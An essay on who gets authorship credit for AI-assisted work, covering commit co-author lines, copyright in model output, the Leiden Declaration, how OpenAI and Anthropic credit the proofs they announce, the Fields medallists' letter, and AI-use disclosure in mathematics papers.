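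Programmers save changes to a project in units called commits. Git, the system most projects use to keep their history, records one author for each commit. A programmer can credit other people by ending the commit's description with a line that begins "Co-authored-by", and GitHub then shows their names and pictures beside the change. Claude Code adds such a line by default, naming Claude and giving an Anthropic e-mail address, though users can switch it off. Commits by Copilot's cloud agent name Copilot as the author and the developer who assigned the task as the co-author.

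Some developers see these lines as honest disclosure. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a change can look for the mistakes agents tend to make, and someone who finds a licensing problem years later can search for other commits written the same way. Without the line, a programmer could pass off the agent's work as her own.

Others see the co-author line as advertising. A project with 200 commits a week would display the product's name about 10,000 times a year for free. Nobody lists a text editor as a co-author, although a text editor doesn't design code. Reviewers also learn very little from the line, since it is the same whether Claude renamed a variable or wrote the whole feature. Linux developers had similar objections to the kernel's own tag before they dropped it.

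A short note of what the agent did, such as "wrote the tests", would be more useful to a reviewer than the product's name, though less valuable to the vendor. For research papers, Guo (2026) suggests in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that authors disclose AI use by function, such as literature search or proof repair, and normally not advertise a particular product. The product's name matters if a model later turns out to have a flaw, but a project can record it somewhere less prominent than the author line.

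### Who owns what an agent writes

The co-author line gives the company no rights in the code. Under OpenAI's terms, the user owns the output and receives any rights OpenAI may have in it. Anthropic's terms provide the same, and GitHub doesn't claim to own Copilot's suggestions. But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of output to build competing models, and neither can promise that another customer won't receive nearly identical code.

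A company can only transfer rights that exist. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that under American law a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work; the author must be human. The US Copyright Office has concluded that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. A programmer who designs a program and rewrites much of what the agent produces probably has copyright in her part. If she types one sentence and accepts 500 lines of code, OpenAI has no claim on them, but she may not be able to stop others from copying them. An employer might therefore not want a public record that lists Copilot as the author.

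Mathematicians care less about ownership. Nobody can own a theorem, so a mathematician's main reward for proving one is being named on the paper.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) reserves authorship credit for people. It came out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 wrote the text over the next eight months and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

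More than 3,300 people had signed by the end of July, according to *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a Silicon Reckoner post by Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who belonged to the working group. None of the signers listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation.

Under the Leiden Declaration, credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". Authors who use AI are responsible for the citations as well as the proof. They have to try to find the earlier work that made the result possible, and if they can't trace it properly, they should say so in the paper. They should also include a section on the tools they used.

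Most publishers already had a similar rule. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science research, requires every author to be an identifiable human and doesn't currently permit collective authorship.

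Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Tom Hales, gave this rule as a reason for not signing. Gowers imagines an AI that reads the literature, chooses problems and solves them, with a computer checking each proof. He argues that a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Harris answers that authorship is a social convention, which people choose for political reasons, so logic can't settle the question. He would limit authorship to those who intend to be authors, and writes that if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author.

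The blocks are a poor comparison, since a model works towards a proof rather than hitting on it by accident. But Harris is right that people have to choose a convention, and he points out that physicists have been doing so for decades. Two teams set rules that they couldn't have derived from the meaning of the word "author". In 1988 a team building a particle detector at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper, and that the first paper would name the engineers too. By 1994 a team at Fermilab, near Chicago, required authors to work twelve hours a week on the experiment.

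Bachman writes in *The Leiden Declaration* that the number of AI-generated proofs will presumably grow faster than the number of human ones and dilute the credit people receive. He can't find a recommendation that addresses this problem.

### A company's name or a model's name

In May 2026 OpenAI published a paper on Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One of the company's internal models had disproved his conjecture about the answer. OpenAI listed itself as the only author.

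In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a dispute over credit for a proof produced with AI. His co-blogger had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

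Bubeck's reason is fair to the engineers who built the model, and Fortnow accepts it for this paper. He compares the paper with one on the Higgs boson that had only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line. But the Higgs paper also listed nearly 3,000 people at the end, and Fortnow thinks OpenAI should name everyone who worked on the model if it publishes its paper formally.

OpenAI gave its other reason in August with Astra's ten results, saying that naming people as authors would misrepresent a proof its system had generated. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes an unnamed author of the Leiden Declaration who called it "extremely political" for OpenAI's people to take all the responsibility and no credit. The individual employees may get no credit, but the company gets plenty when its name is the only one on the paper.

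Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its mathematical results. It doesn't seem to have explained why, as OpenAI has for its own practice, but OpenAI's argument supports Anthropic's practice better than OpenAI's. If the author line should reflect what produced the proof, it should name the model. The drawback is that Claude can't answer for a mistake a year later, so somebody at Anthropic has to. "Claude" is also a brand, so Anthropic's practice promotes a company just as OpenAI's does, and the ACM's rules would forbid both.

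In February 2026, four physicists published a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He was listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the four had used extensively, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

Fortnow proposes a test that would stop this from becoming normal for customers. He treats a model as a tool once the company has released it, so a mathematician who solves a problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but doesn't need to name the company as a co-author. This fits the vendors' terms, which leave ownership of the output with the user.

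A company can also get the credit without appearing on the paper. In August, students at Caltech planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI on open problems. Anthropic agreed to provide $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI pledged a matching sum. Tasmin Chu drafted an open letter against the event. Its signatories feared that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". This fear was reasonable because a headline about what students had done with Claude would have promoted Claude, no matter whose names were on the proofs. Kakaes reports that both companies later withdrew and that the students, after talking to their critics, redesigned the event around finding new proofs of old results.

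### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, within a week of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint letter. Tao (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the letter grew out of a week of discussions, and he regretted not having time to consult more people. Maryna Viazovska, whose sphere-packing proof Math, Inc. had translated, also signed the letter.

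The medallists spend most of the letter arguing that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They discuss credit in a few lines. They write that solutions often come out "in a rush", which leaves no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

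The medallists named no company and gave no examples, but haste and missing citations plausibly go together. A model can finish a proof in days, while a specialist may need several weeks to find out whose ideas it used. Stephen Miller's misconduct charge in August was about a citation that he said a web search would have found. The medallists didn't propose a rule for who should sign an AI's proof, or say how long a company should wait before announcing one.

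More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but some mathematicians were unimpressed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wondered why anyone had expected corporations to share mathematicians' aims. He added that universities had spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they wrote, so it was strange to blame machines for becoming good at writing them. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to call for a different reward system.

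The other response came from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. He accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever solves a hard problem first, and compares this with satellite navigation, which made an old and valued skill unnecessary. A company can cite the people whose work it built on however easy the problem has become, so the comparison doesn't address the complaint about attribution, though it may be a good answer to nostalgia.

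Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of the letter but objected to the suggestion that mathematicians ought to care more about understanding than about solving problems. Many mathematicians, including him, have a different temperament, and he didn't want to tell them it was wrong. He is also a Fields medallist, and says that OpenAI has given him free, early access to models but has never paid him. András Juhász of Oxford, who admits he fears for his own job, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should keep the ability to explore mathematics, but should not preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

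Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* that academics give new and compelling "motivated explanations" credit similar to what they have given new proofs. That would reward work such as Melanie Matchett Wood's readable version of an AI-generated result. It would also give young mathematicians something to be known for when a company has already announced the theorem, at least until models can explain theorems equally well.

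### Who signs the theorem?

Suppose a mathematician chooses an open problem in geometry and spends three weeks on it with an AI model. She rejects its first two approaches and tells it to try a method from a 2016 paper by two people she has never met. The model then finds the crucial step by itself, and Lean confirms the proof.

The table shows who would sign the paper. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic follow each company's practice for results it announces itself, so they describe a case in which she was helping with a company project.

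| Rule or practice | Named as author | Not named as author |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | The mathematician | The model, which she describes in a section on tools |
| ACM | The mathematician, if she contributed enough to the ideas and the writing | The model, and the company as a body |
| OpenAI | "OpenAI" | The mathematician, unless the company adds her, and its own staff |
| Anthropic | "Claude" | The mathematician, unless the company adds her |
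| Fortnow, if the model is public | The mathematician | The company and the model |

She has the most to lose on a company project, where the company decides who is named as an author. Buckmaster was in a similar position when, by his account, OpenAI offered to let him write up its proof without Alpöge.

The Leiden rule may give her too much credit, since she would be the only author of a proof whose hardest step she didn't find. In a thought experiment of Fortnow's, you write a paper with a student by e-mail, contributing equally, and then discover that the student was mostly forwarding your messages to ChatGPT and returning the answers. Fortnow thinks the student's name should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange to call it yours alone.

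Guo would give credit only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, even if a person did all of the work by hand. The mathematician would keep the credit for choosing the problem, and perhaps for suggesting the 2016 method. To be sure about the method, someone would have to rerun the model without her hint and see whether it tried that approach anyway.

The result would also depend on when they ran the test. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicist Alex Lupsasca published new symmetries of black holes, work he called "one of my coolest calculations". A couple of months later, a new version of ChatGPT completed the calculations in less than half an hour. It would be unfair to take away his credit because of a tool that didn't exist when he did the work, so Guo's rule would have to use the tools available then.

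The two people who wrote the 2016 paper aren't authors under any of these rules. That is normal, since mathematicians cite the work they rely on and don't add its writers as co-authors. Here the mathematician knows the paper and will cite it. But if the model had learned the method in training and used it without being told to, she might not realise there was anyone to cite. Replacing "OpenAI" with a person's name wouldn't have given Miller his missing citation, because he needed someone to check the literature before the announcement.

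### What authors disclose

Mathematicians now disclose AI use much more often, though they disagree about who should be named as author. Abrishami found that the share of new papers mentioning AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors disclosing what they were already doing, particularly after the Leiden Declaration asked them to.

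Readers can't tell whose ideas are in a paper from a statement that the authors "used AI". In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements and researchers to treat them as an integral part of their work. His essay begins with one. He used an OpenAI model to find examples and legal precedents, to remind him of words he could define but not recall, and to help with the bibliography, but he wrote all the text himself.

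A mathematician who guided a model could use a statement on AI use to say which decisions she made and which step the model found. Readers would have to trust her, as open-source maintainers trust contributors who say how they used an agent. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking every new paper in two fields for a week in September and writing politely to some of the authors about their duty to report their methods. Journals can go further and reject a paper that lacks a proper statement, but they have no such power over a company that publishes its proof on its own website.
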